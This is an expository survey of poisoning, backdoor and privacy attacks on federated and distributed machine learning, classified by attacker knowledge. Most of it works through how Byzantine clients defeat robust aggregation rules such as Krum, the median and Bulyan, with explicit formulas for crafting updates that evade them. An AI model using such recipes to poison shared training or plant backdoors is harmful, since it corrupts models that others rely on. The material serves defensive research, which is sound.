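# Attacks on distributed machine learning, classified by attacker knowledge, learning model and effect

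## How distributed learning works and where it can be attacked

Distributed machine learning means training one model on many machines. It began as a way to save time. Engineers with more data than one computer could handle spread the work over a cluster, and the machines and data all belonged to one owner. Learning from data that hospitals, banks and phone users cannot or will not hand over has since become at least as important a reason to use it. A model trained on all their data would often be better than one that any of them could train alone. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method for this case and named it federated learning. Each machine keeps its raw data and sends only the results of local training. According to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), Google uses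 federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

The machines or organisations that train on their own data are called clients, or sometimes workers, and the machine that combines their results is called the server. A client can send bad results because the server cannot inspect the data behind them; distributed learning is meant to keep that data hidden from the server. Clients also send out numbers computed from private records and have little control over who studies them. Most attacks on distributed learning exploit one of these two weaknesses.

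### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. The server first selects some of the available clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends these clients a training program and the current weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Each client runs the program on its own data and sends back an update, which is a gradient or a change in the weights. The server combines the updates using a formula called the aggregation rule, and then uses the result to change the model. By the paper's rough figures, training a model for phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each, and lasts one to ten days.

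The simplest aggregation rule is the mean. Let wₜ be the weights at the start of round t, and let client k hold nₖ of the n training examples. The client computes gₖ, the gradient: a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which the error on its data rises fastest. The server steps the other way, by an amount that the learning rate η controls:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

In what McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client sends one gradient per round, which is inefficient when the client has a fast processor but a slow connection. In their alternative, FedAvg (federated averaging), each client updates the weights itself, w ← w − η∇Fₖ(w), where Fₖ is the average error on its own data, and repeats this step on successive batches. The server then takes the weighted mean of the clients' final weights. The two methods are equivalent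 if each client takes only one step, using all its local data. But a client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it sends anything. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

The choice between FedSGD and FedAvg also matters to an attacker. A FedSGD message is a gradient taken at weights that every participant knows, so it is directly linked to the client's data. A FedAvg message is the sum of many steps, most of them taken at intermediate weights that never left the client, which makes the data harder to recover. But the extra local training makes dishonest clients harder to spot. Where data are non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client, long local training makes honest clients' updates diverge, and Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy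 Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that honest updates may then look like outliers.

### What one client can do to a mean

Ten clients with equal amounts of data might train a model with a single weight. Nine of them compute a gradient of 1 and send it, but the tenth sends −19. The sum is 9 − 19 = −10 and the mean is −1, so the server takes a step of the usual size in the opposite direction.

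Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved the general case in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). A single client can make the mean of n updates equal any chosen value U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other updates, which here is 10·(−1) − 9 = −19. The proof works for a model with any number of weights, and for any rule that multiplies each client's update by a fixed non-zero number and adds up the results. A weighted mean is therefore no safer than a plain one, and may be less safe if the server relies on each client to report how many examples it holds. Blanchard and colleagues use the term Byzantine, from the older study of unreliable computer networks, for a client that may send anything, through fault or malice.

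Their formula includes the sum of the honest updates, which a real attacker may not know but hardly needs in this example. If the attacker knows only that the nine others will all send the same number, between 0.5 and 1.5, it can send −19 and the mean will land between −1.45 and −0.55, which still moves the model the wrong way. Not knowing the honest updates matters more when the server uses something other than a mean. The median of nine 1s and one −19 is 1, so against robust aggregation rules like the median, the attacker has to send something less conspicuous.

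### Few organisations or very many devices

How much a malicious client can achieve depends on how many honest clients train with it. In cross-silo learning, the clients are a few known organisations, typically 2 to 100 according to Avent and colleagues, and all of them usually take part in every round. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or sensors. There can be as many as ten billion of them, and the server cannot address them individually. Each device will probably take part only once in training a given model.

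If one of ten hospitals is dishonest, the malicious fraction, meaning the share of clients the attacker controls, is 10 per cent, and that hospital takes part in every round. To reach the same fraction among a million phones, an attacker would need 100,000 of them, and the number in any one round would still depend on the server's random draw. Fake clients may be easier to obtain than stolen ones, and Dang and colleagues list Sybil attacks, in which one party takes on many identities, among the threats from inside. The best-known systems in production are cross-device, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with practitioners, and researchers have studied cross-silo systems less. An experiment with ten or twenty clients, a fifth of them malicious, is therefore more relevant to a consortium of banks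 than to the maker of a phone keyboard.

### Other arrangements

Some systems have no server. In peer-to-peer training, each client takes a local step and then averages its weights with those of a few neighbours in a network. There is no single current model, but the local models gradually converge. A client's neighbours receive its individual weights, which normally only the server would see, and Avent and colleagues call protecting clients' data from one another an important open challenge. Data centres also often train without a standing server, and the machines sum their gradients among themselves in an operation called AllReduce.

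Split learning cuts a neural network between two layers. The client runs its data through the first part and sends the intermediate values to the server, which runs the second part and returns the gradients at the cut. In the basic version, the server also needs the labels (the right answers). A U-shaped version keeps the last layers on the client, so the labels stay there too. The raw data never leave the client, but the intermediate values can still reveal a good deal about them.

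Pipeline training also divides a network by layers, but among many workers, because the whole model is too big for any one of them. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters this way across as many as 176 untrusted workers. Workers pass activations (the outputs of their layers) forward and the gradients of those activations back. What a dishonest worker sends reaches the next worker without being averaged with anything else. The error can grow as it passes through later layers, and a detector may notice it only several stages later, where it is liable to blame an honest worker.

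Data can also be split by feature instead of by person. For example, a bank and a shop in the same town may have the same customers but know different things about them. Training a model on data split this way is called vertical federated learning. *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (2024) describes how it works. The parties first match their customer lists. Each passive client then runs its own features through its own model and sends the output to the active client, which holds the labels. The active client computes the error and returns gradients. This method is much more common in research papers than in practice. In *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that real deployments remain limited and that some common situations have few or no workable algorithms.

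### The attacks, stage by stage

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data but follows the training procedure |
| Training | Model poisoning | Corrupts the update itself, regardless of the data |
| Training | Backdoor | Plants a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs of the attacker's choice |
| Sharing of updates or models | Gradient leakage | Reconstructs training data from shared updates |
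| Sharing of updates or models | Membership inference | Finds out whether a given record was in the training data |
| Sharing of updates or models | Property inference | Finds out some general fact about the training data |
| After training | Evasion | Alters an input so that the finished model gets it wrong |
| After training | Model extraction | Recovers a model's weights or design, usually by querying it |

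Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning. A model poisoner can send any update that corrupted data would produce, and also updates that no plausible data would produce, such as the −19. Avent and colleagues conclude that a defence that stopped model poisoning by an attacker who can see the whole model would also stop data poisoning.

A backdoor is an effect of an attack, and an attacker can produce it by poisoning either the training data or the model updates. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoors require control of the inputs at the time of use as well as of the training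 data. That is too narrow for federated learning. A client that controls its own update can train the model to classify all green cars as birds, even without the mark, so it does not need to control the inputs when the model is used.

Gradient leakage needs no interference with training. An honest-but-curious attacker, who follows the protocol but studies what it receives, can start from random dummy data, compute the gradient that data would give, and adjust the data until the gradient matches the one the client sent. Even this is unnecessary if the model takes word counts as its input, because the non-zero entries of the gradient then show exactly which words the user typed, as McMahan and colleagues noted in 2016. They thought that summed gradients from a dense image network would be harder to attack, and large batches did give a fair amount of protection for some years, but they give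 much less now. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 by observing a single round of FedSGD, without modifying the model.

*From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes two sources of privacy leaks besides single updates. An attacker can use the finished model to infer whether a record was in the training data, and can compare models from successive rounds to learn when records of a certain kind first entered that data. NIST discusses privacy only for models already in use, so it omits leaks specific to distributed training.

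Evasion and model extraction work much as they do against any other model, except that a client in ordinary federated learning already has the weights. It doesn't need to extract the model, and it can prepare evasive inputs on its own copy. In split, pipeline and feature-split training, no one outside the server needs to hold the complete model, so an attacker still has reason to extract it.

### Knowledge, model and effect

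Three questions serve to sort these attacks: what the attacker knows, what kind of model it attacks, and what it achieves.

NIST distinguishes three effects of attacks: loss of availability (the model stops being useful), loss of integrity (it gives the answers the attacker wants) and loss of privacy. Poisoning attacks are usually divided into untargeted ones, which lower accuracy overall, and targeted ones, which change the answers on a few inputs and leave the rest unchanged. Avent and colleagues regard these as the ends of a scale. An attack that degrades the model for everyone except one small group of clients falls between them.

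The kind of model, meaning both its mathematical form and how training is arranged across machines, determines which values an attacker can read or alter and how much those values reveal. Word counts are easy to recover from them, for example, while images take some work. The arrangement matters because a pipeline worker handles activations and a federated client handles gradients.

The literature describes an attacker's knowledge with three terms borrowed from computer security. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals completely. A black-box attacker knows only what it can observe from outside, such as a customer who submits inputs and reads the answers. A grey-box attacker knows part of the internals, for instance the design of the network but not its weights.

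These terms don't fit distributed learning well. The server sends the weights to every selected client, so Avent and colleagues consider the black-box case mostly irrelevant to federated learning. They add a "stale whitebox" case for an attacker whose copy of the model dates from an earlier round. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, which no single client does, so the same malicious client is white-box by Avent and colleagues' definition and grey-box by NIST's. Neither label specifies whether the attacker can see what the other clients send, which was the only information the formula required in the ten-client example. Blanchard and colleagues assumed an omniscient attacker, who sees every honest update and knows the aggregation rule.

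## The case for assuming an attacker who knows everything

Blanchard and colleagues assume an omniscient attacker who coordinates all the malicious clients. Few real attackers could match this one, but a proof that covers it also covers every weaker attacker. A server that is safe only while outsiders don't know its aggregation rule becomes unsafe if a leaked configuration file reveals the rule. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) also allows malicious clients to collude and to know the state of every other client. On this view, attacks should be classified by the fraction of malicious clients they need and the aggregation rules they defeat, not by what the attacker knows.

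### A fault model from distributed computing

Distributed systems engineers classify faults by how far a component can stray from its intended behaviour. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) lists four kinds. In a crash fault, the component loses its internal state; in an omission fault, it doesn't respond to some inputs; in a timing fault, it responds too early or too late; and in a Byzantine fault, it may do anything. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced the name "Byzantine" in 1982, in a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

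The classical remedy is replication, in which several machines do the same work and the system keeps the majority answer. Blanchard and colleagues explain why this suits training badly. If all the machines compute a gradient on the same data, the server can compare their answers but loses the benefit of having many machines. If each uses its own data, honest answers differ, and nobody else can check that a gradient came from real data. The server can then at best get close to the honest updates. That may be enough, since training tolerates some noise and doesn't need exact agreement, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) note in *Fall of Empires*.

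### What no rule can do

A single malicious client can set the mean, weighted or not, to any value it chooses, as the client that sent −19 did. The server could prevent this by giving that client a weight of zero, but it would have to know which client was malicious.

Other rules can do better, but only while honest clients are in the majority. Suppose ten clients train a model with one weight, and five send 0 while the other five send 100. The server knows that five are malicious but not which five. The right answer is 0 if the first group is honest and 100 if the second is. Any number the server picks is at least 50 away from one of these answers, and the attacker can make the possible error as large as it likes by sending a more extreme number. A cleverer formula would not help, because the server receives the same ten numbers in both cases. An attacker with more than half the clients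 can create the same ambiguity using only some of them.

A server with its own trusted data could break the tie by testing each update on that data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) leaves such methods out of its analysis because a server often has no clean dataset.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

For each weight, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that the clients sent. As long as most clients are honest, this median lies between two honest values. The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. To withstand f malicious clients, the server drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest.

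Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, compares whole updates. For each update Vᵢ the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

It adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the others. For example, if five clients, one of them malicious, send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 10, then n − f − 2 is 2, so two neighbours count towards each score.

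| Update | Nearest two | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 75.69 + 79.21 | 154.90 |

The mean of all five clients is 2.86, while the four honest clients average 1.075. Krum selects 1.0, the median is 1.1 and the trimmed mean is about 1.13, so all three robust rules come close to the honest average.

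Counting only near neighbours, as Krum does, matters because two colluding clients can beat a simpler rule that chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest updates add up to 5, one malicious client sends 85 and the other sends 15. The mean of all seven is then 15, and the update nearest the mean always has the smallest total, so the server adopts 15. Krum would not choose that update, because the client that sent it would need three close neighbours and has none.

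Krum's guarantee has two conditions. The first is 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n clients are malicious, which allows up to 23 malicious clients out of 50. The second is that the length of the true gradient must exceed the typical error of one client's estimate by a factor that depends on n and f. The error arises because each client estimates the gradient from a sample of its data. With 50 clients, 12 of them malicious, Blanchard and colleagues' formula puts the factor at about 23.6. The error falls only with the square root of the number of examples per gradient, so reducing it 23.6-fold takes more than 500 times as many examples. Xie and colleagues add that the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, so the second condition eventually fails unless the error vanishes too.

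### Attacks that stay close to the honest updates

Two of Krum's inventors gave the first warning about it. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argued that a proof of convergence is not enough for a model with many weights, because the attacker can steer training to a poor solution. Krum compares updates by distance, and in such a model a large error in one weight barely changes the distance. If honest clients typically differ by 1 in each of a million weights, the squared distance between their updates is about a million. An error of 100 in a single weight adds only 10,000, or 1 per cent. El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a rule called Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then takes a trimmed mean of the set, weight by weight. Bulyan tolerates at most (n − 3)/4 malicious clients out of n.

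Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) went further in *A Little Is Enough*, with an attack that uses no large errors. Honest updates differ because clients compute them on different examples. A malicious value within that spread looks honest, but many such values on the same side of the mean can still harm the model. For each weight, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and every client it controls sends μ − zσ. A larger z does more harm but makes the malicious values easier to filter out.

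To find the largest safe z, suppose the attacker controls m of n clients and wants its own value to be the median. It needs a majority of ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ values at or beyond that point (the brackets mean rounding down). Its own clients supply m of them, so s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m honest clients must happen to lie further out still. If honest values follow a normal distribution, and φ(z) is the share of such a distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean, the condition is

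φ(z) < (n − m − s) / (n − m)

By symmetry, the same z works below the mean. With 50 clients, a majority is 26. An attacker who controls 12 clients needs 14 of the 38 honest ones to be further out, so φ(z) must stay below 24/38 and z can be at most about 0.34. An attacker who controls 24 needs only 2 of the 26 honest ones, so the limit on φ(z) rises to 24/26 and the maximum z to about 1.43.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the bound in this form in *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks. The first version of Baruch and colleagues' paper has (n − s)/n on the right-hand side, which gives 1.75 standard deviations with 24 malicious clients. That is too high, because the two helpers must come from the 26 honest clients, and we would expect to find only one at that distance.

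When all clients draw their data from the same distribution, an attacker who sees only the data of the clients it controls can estimate μ and σ. Baruch and colleagues used such an attacker to damage Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which were supposed to withstand one who could see everything. The proofs for these defenses are valid, but they assume that honest updates lie close together. The published *A Little Is Enough* states in its abstract that the attack's success depends on high variance between clients' gradients. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, wondered whether its message, that "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work", was a tautology. It is close to one, but an operator still needs to know that ordinary training can violate the hypothesis.

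Baruch and colleagues' experiments used small image classifiers. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network had about a million weights and reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. A fifth of the clients were malicious and sent values one standard deviation from the mean. For that malicious fraction and about 50 clients, the formula above allows a z of less than 0.3. The runs therefore show that robust rules lose accuracy even when the attacker isn't guaranteed to capture the median, but they don't test the bound. The plain mean lost the least accuracy because it averages the malicious values with all the honest ones. In a similar test on handwritten digits, 24 per cent of clients sent values 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which moves the mean by only 0.36 standard deviations.

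The same method can plant a backdoor. With 12 of 51 clients and a z of 0.2, Baruch and colleagues trained the CIFAR10 network to assign any picture with a bright square in its corner to one chosen class. The attack success rate was 81 per cent under the trimmed mean, 84 under Bulyan and 95 under Krum. It was only 7 per cent under the plain mean, but with a stronger setting on the digits, the attack succeeded against the mean every time.

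### Why a small distance does not ensure progress

The second attack, inner product manipulation, exploits the fact that an aggregated gradient can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. The server moves the model against the aggregated gradient, so the error falls only if the angle between the aggregated and true gradients is less than 90 degrees, meaning their inner product is positive. In a model with one weight, the two gradients must have the same sign. Suppose a rule guarantees a result within 0.3 of the true gradient. Early in training, when the gradient is 5, this guarantees the correct sign. Near the minimum, however, the gradient may be 0.1, and the rule can return −0.2, which moves the model the wrong way.

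Blanchard and colleagues included a positive inner product in their definition of resilience, but could prove that Krum meets this condition only when the gradient is large compared with the noise. Xie and colleagues designed their attack for cases the proof doesn't cover. Their malicious clients all send −ε times the mean of the honest updates, where ε is positive.

To attack the median, malicious clients should send values that lie beyond every honest one. In Xie and colleagues' example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The median is then −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean. They prove that such an attack exists when honest clients outnumber malicious ones by one and every component of the gradient is small enough. For 25 clients, 12 of them malicious, the threshold is about 0.29 standard deviations.

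Attacking Krum requires a small ε, which keeps the malicious updates close to the honest ones. The malicious updates are also identical, so the distance between them is zero. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious ones send −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and picks the update with the lowest score. A malicious update's nearest neighbours are the other two malicious updates and the honest updates 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against an omniscient attacker who sent a greatly scaled-up reversed gradient, an attack that Krum resists. Giving the attacker full knowledge does not make an experiment a worst case, since the attacker may use that knowledge badly.

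Xie and colleagues also trained a small network on CIFAR10 with 25 clients. With 12 malicious clients, the median failed at every positive ε they tried. With 11, Krum failed at ε values up to 1 but withstood the attack at ε = 10. An ε of 0.1 defeated both rules, so the attacker would not have needed to know which one the server was using. At that ε, the theorem for Krum requires at least 885 honest clients, but the attack succeeded with 14, so it works far more easily than the theorem suggests.

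*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes the two attacks in a common form. Every malicious client sends the estimated honest mean plus a multiple of an attack direction, which is minus the standard deviation in one case and minus the mean itself in the other. Classified by rule and malicious fraction, the results of 2019 look like this:

| Rule | Design limit, out of 50 clients | Share of accuracy lost to A Little Is Enough, a fifth malicious | Inner product manipulation |
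|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 28% | Not tested |
| Median | 24 | Not tested | Fails with 12 of 25 malicious |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 45% | Not tested |
| Krum | 23 | 66% | Fails with 11 of 25 malicious |
| Bulyan | 11 | 52% | Not tested |

Every robust rule in the table failed or lost accuracy within its design limit. These results are now seven years old, and Zhang and colleagues still include both attacks in their benchmark. The main change since then is on the defending side. Many robust methods now have each client send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, in place of the latest one:

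mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gₜ

The sampling noise partly cancels in the average, so honest updates move closer together and malicious updates are harder to hide. Ruan and colleagues proved in 2026 that noise causes an unavoidable error in robust training without momentum, and that momentum removes this part of the error.

### The error that non-IID data impose

Momentum does not remove differences that come from the data. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an odd number of clients split as evenly as possible between the values −1 and +1. The true mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return −1 or +1. The same problem occurs in training, even without an attacker. With 20 honest clients and handwritten digits in which each digit was rarer than the one before, the plain mean reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, Krum 89.9 and the median 80.4. Krum and the median had treated the clients with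 rare digits as outliers.

In a mimic attack, all the attacker's clients copy one honest client, which then counts several times over. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on non-IID digits with 5 of 25 clients malicious. Accuracy fell to 64 per cent under the median and 37 per cent under Krum, but stayed at 93 per cent under the plain mean.

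Their remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. With groups of two, accuracy under the mimic attack rose to 79 per cent for the median and 53 per cent for Krum. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that bucketing is weak in the worst case. One malicious member can control a group's average, so if the five malicious clients land in different groups, they control 5 of 13 groups, or 38 per cent, though they make up only 20 per cent of the clients. The random grouping may also fail to bring the honest averages closer together in some rounds, and an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, averages each update with those closest to it.

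But no preprocessing can remove the error entirely. Suppose that ten clients, two of them malicious, train a model with one weight w. The error on client i's data is ½(w − tᵢ)², where tᵢ is the weight that suits its data best. Eight clients report data with tᵢ = 0, and two report data with tᵢ = 1. If those two are malicious, the best weight for the honest clients is 0. If they are honest, two of the other eight are malicious, and the best weight is 2/8 = 0.25. The server receives the same reports in both cases. Its safest choice is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 either way and adds ½ · 0.125² ≈ 0.0078 to the error.

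Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every algorithm faces an error of this kind, at least proportional to δζ²/μ. Here δ is the malicious fraction, ζ² limits how much honest clients' gradients differ, and μ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum. It makes no difference how long training runs. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, sharpened the result. They pointed out that no fixed ζ² exists even for simple least-squares regression, where the differences between clients' gradients can grow without limit as the weights move. They therefore assume that the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean gradient is at most

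G² + B² · ‖honest mean gradient‖²

G covers the disagreement that remains at the best common model, where the mean gradient is zero, and B the disagreement that grows with the gradient. The final error ε of any algorithm then satisfies

ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

and no algorithm can guarantee anything unless f/n < 1/(2 + B²). In the ten-client example μ is 1, B is 0 and G² is 3/16, so the bound is ⅛ · ⅓ · 3/16 ≈ 0.0078. The example meets it exactly.

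The example also supports leaving attacker knowledge out of the classification. The attacker doesn't read anyone's update or know the aggregation rule in either case. Its clients only train on data that an honest client might have had. This lower bound on the error therefore applies even against attackers who know very little.

The condition on f/n lowers the limit of one half. If B² is 2, a quarter of the clients is enough to defeat every algorithm. Allouah and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit. Four robust rules, all with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed as soon as the malicious fraction passed a quarter. Before 2023, theory put the limit at one half and could not explain such failures. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that B² can be as large as 2(L/μ − 1) in the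 worst case, where L is the largest curvature and μ the smallest. If L/μ is 10, B² could reach 18, and the guarantee would then hold only below 5 per cent malicious clients.

The error floor disappears if a model has enough weights to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all vanish at the same point, so G and the bound are both zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the true optimum despite malicious clients, provided that B² times the malicious fraction is small. They argue that most realistic deep learning models can fit the data in this way. If so, the limit on the malicious fraction matters more for large networks than the error floor does.

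### Theorems of 2025 and 2026

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure how far particular rules are from the best possible. They define a robustness coefficient κ as the largest value an attacker can force for the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean, divided by the variance of the honest updates. When f of n clients are malicious, no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.46 for 12 malicious clients out of 50. For the same numbers, their formulas put Krum's κ between 1.7 and 8.5. MultiKrum averages the updates with the lowest scores instead of keeping only one, and its κ is between 1.8 and 5.5 when it averages 38 of them. Engineers had long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, and the paper gave the first proof that it is robust, nine years after its introduction. Because the two ranges overlap, the theory does not yet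 establish which rule is safer in this case.

Ruan and colleagues connect κ to training. They show that the error left by non-IID data is of the order

κG² / (1 − κB²)

with or without momentum, and that this cannot be improved for robust rules in general. Putting in the smallest possible κ gives fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f), the same expression as in Allouah and colleagues' bound. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends the analysis to Muon, a newer training method that reshapes the momentum before each step. Its upper bound also contains a term for non-IID data that no choice of step size or momentum removes, although the paper does not prove this term to be the smallest possible.

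User-level differential privacy, which limits how much the trained model can depend on any one client's entire dataset, sets another lower limit on the error. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a lower bound for systems that must provide both this privacy and protection against malicious clients. Even with no malicious clients, the bound grows in proportion to the number of weights and falls with the square of the number of clients. A small consortium training a large model therefore faces a large minimum error from the privacy requirement alone.

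### How far the worst case is from a real attacker

An obvious objection is that no such attacker exists. An attacker who can read every honest client's update has probably broken into the server, and could then change the model directly. Xie and colleagues gave the attacker 44 and 48 per cent of the clients in their experiments, far more than most evidence from deployed systems suggests. Defences can also harm honest clients when there is no attacker, as happened to the clients with rare digits.

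Defenders of the worst-case assumption have a good reply on attacker knowledge, since much of the danger would remain even if the attacker were not omniscient. Baruch and colleagues' attacker used only the data of its own clients, and the floor for non-IID data holds even without spying. Bareilles and colleagues add that research suggests an equivalence between attacks on gradients and data poisoning, which also threatens models trained on a single machine. If that is right, robust aggregation matters well beyond systems that accept updates from strangers. But the equivalence has limits. The central result of *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) is that Byzantine clients harm a model's performance on new data more than data poisoning does. An operator who faces only data poisoners but plans for Byzantine clients is therefore preparing for more damage than the poisoners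 can cause.

The reply is weaker on the malicious fraction, f, because the guarantees take f as given and nothing in the theory helps an operator choose it. The guarantee no longer holds if f is set too low, but setting it too high makes the server discard updates from honest clients. For example, a trimmed mean set to withstand 24 malicious clients out of 50 discards 48 of the 50 values it receives for each weight.

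## The case for stating exactly what the attacker knows

An operator who knows that an attack defeats the trimmed mean with control of a quarter of the clients still needs to know what information the attack requires to judge whether anyone could carry it out. Any participant could try an attack that requires only the attacker's own data, but if it also requires every honest client's update, the attacker must first break into the server or the network. On this view, a classification should list each piece of information an attack requires, and researchers should compare two attacks only after comparing their lists.

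Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *PoisonedFL* that existing model poisoning attacks do poorly against defences, require honest clients' updates or data, or both. Similarly, according to *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks, many backdoor studies rely on unrealistic assumptions about the attacker.

### Four components of a centrally trained model

Researchers had a scheme for itemising knowledge before they applied it to distributed learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe what an attacker knows about a centrally trained model as a tuple, or ordered list, of four components:

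θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features the model takes as input, f the learning algorithm (including the objective it minimises) and w the trained weights. For a spam filter, D might be a million labelled emails, X the counts of certain words, f logistic regression and w one number per word. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only a substitute for that item. A spammer's D̂ could be the emails in his own inbox.

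| Setting | Tuple | Biggio and Roli's label |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, f, w) | White-box |
| Limited knowledge, substitute data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Grey-box |
| Limited knowledge, substitute algorithm | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Grey-box |
| Zero knowledge | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Black-box |

A spammer without the real weights can train a surrogate filter on his own emails, rewrite a message until the surrogate lets it through, and send it to the real filter. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied when this works. The attack transfers better when the surrogate's gradients point in nearly the same direction as the target's, and simple models usually make better surrogates than complex ones. The hat that marks a surrogate can therefore stand for a very good substitute or a nearly useless one.

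Biggio and Roli add that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker always knows something about the target. For example, adding code that never runs will not fool a malware detector that monitors what a program does when it runs, so the attacker has to know at least what kind of features the detector uses. Similarly, anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

Even for central training, authors disagree about the labels. Demontis and colleagues, who include both Biggio and Roli, use "black-box" for (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), which *Wild Patterns* calls grey-box. Biggio and Roli call an attacker who can query a model and see its confidence scores black-box, but Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues call the same attacker grey-box in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2021). Writing out the tuple resolves the first disagreement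 but not the second, because none of the four components records whether the attacker can query the model.

### What a client, a server and a user can see

A federated client knows X, f and w exactly but only its own share of D, so by the tuple its knowledge is limited.

Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, argue that the usual labels suit central training and leave out two things that matter in federated learning: the clients' private data and the training process that connects them. They classify knowledge by the attacker's position instead. An attacker with "client-side knowledge" has the shared model, its own local model and its own dataset. "Server-side knowledge" includes the shared model after each round, every client's update and the identity of the clients in the round. "Outsider-side knowledge" is only the finished model's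 outputs. In ordinary federated learning, without encryption, the positions differ as follows:

| Item | Client | Server | Outside user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | Yes | Yes | No, only outputs |
| Other clients' raw data | No | No | No |
| Other clients' updates | No | Yes | No |
| Aggregation rule | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Number of clients in the round | Usually not | Yes | No |

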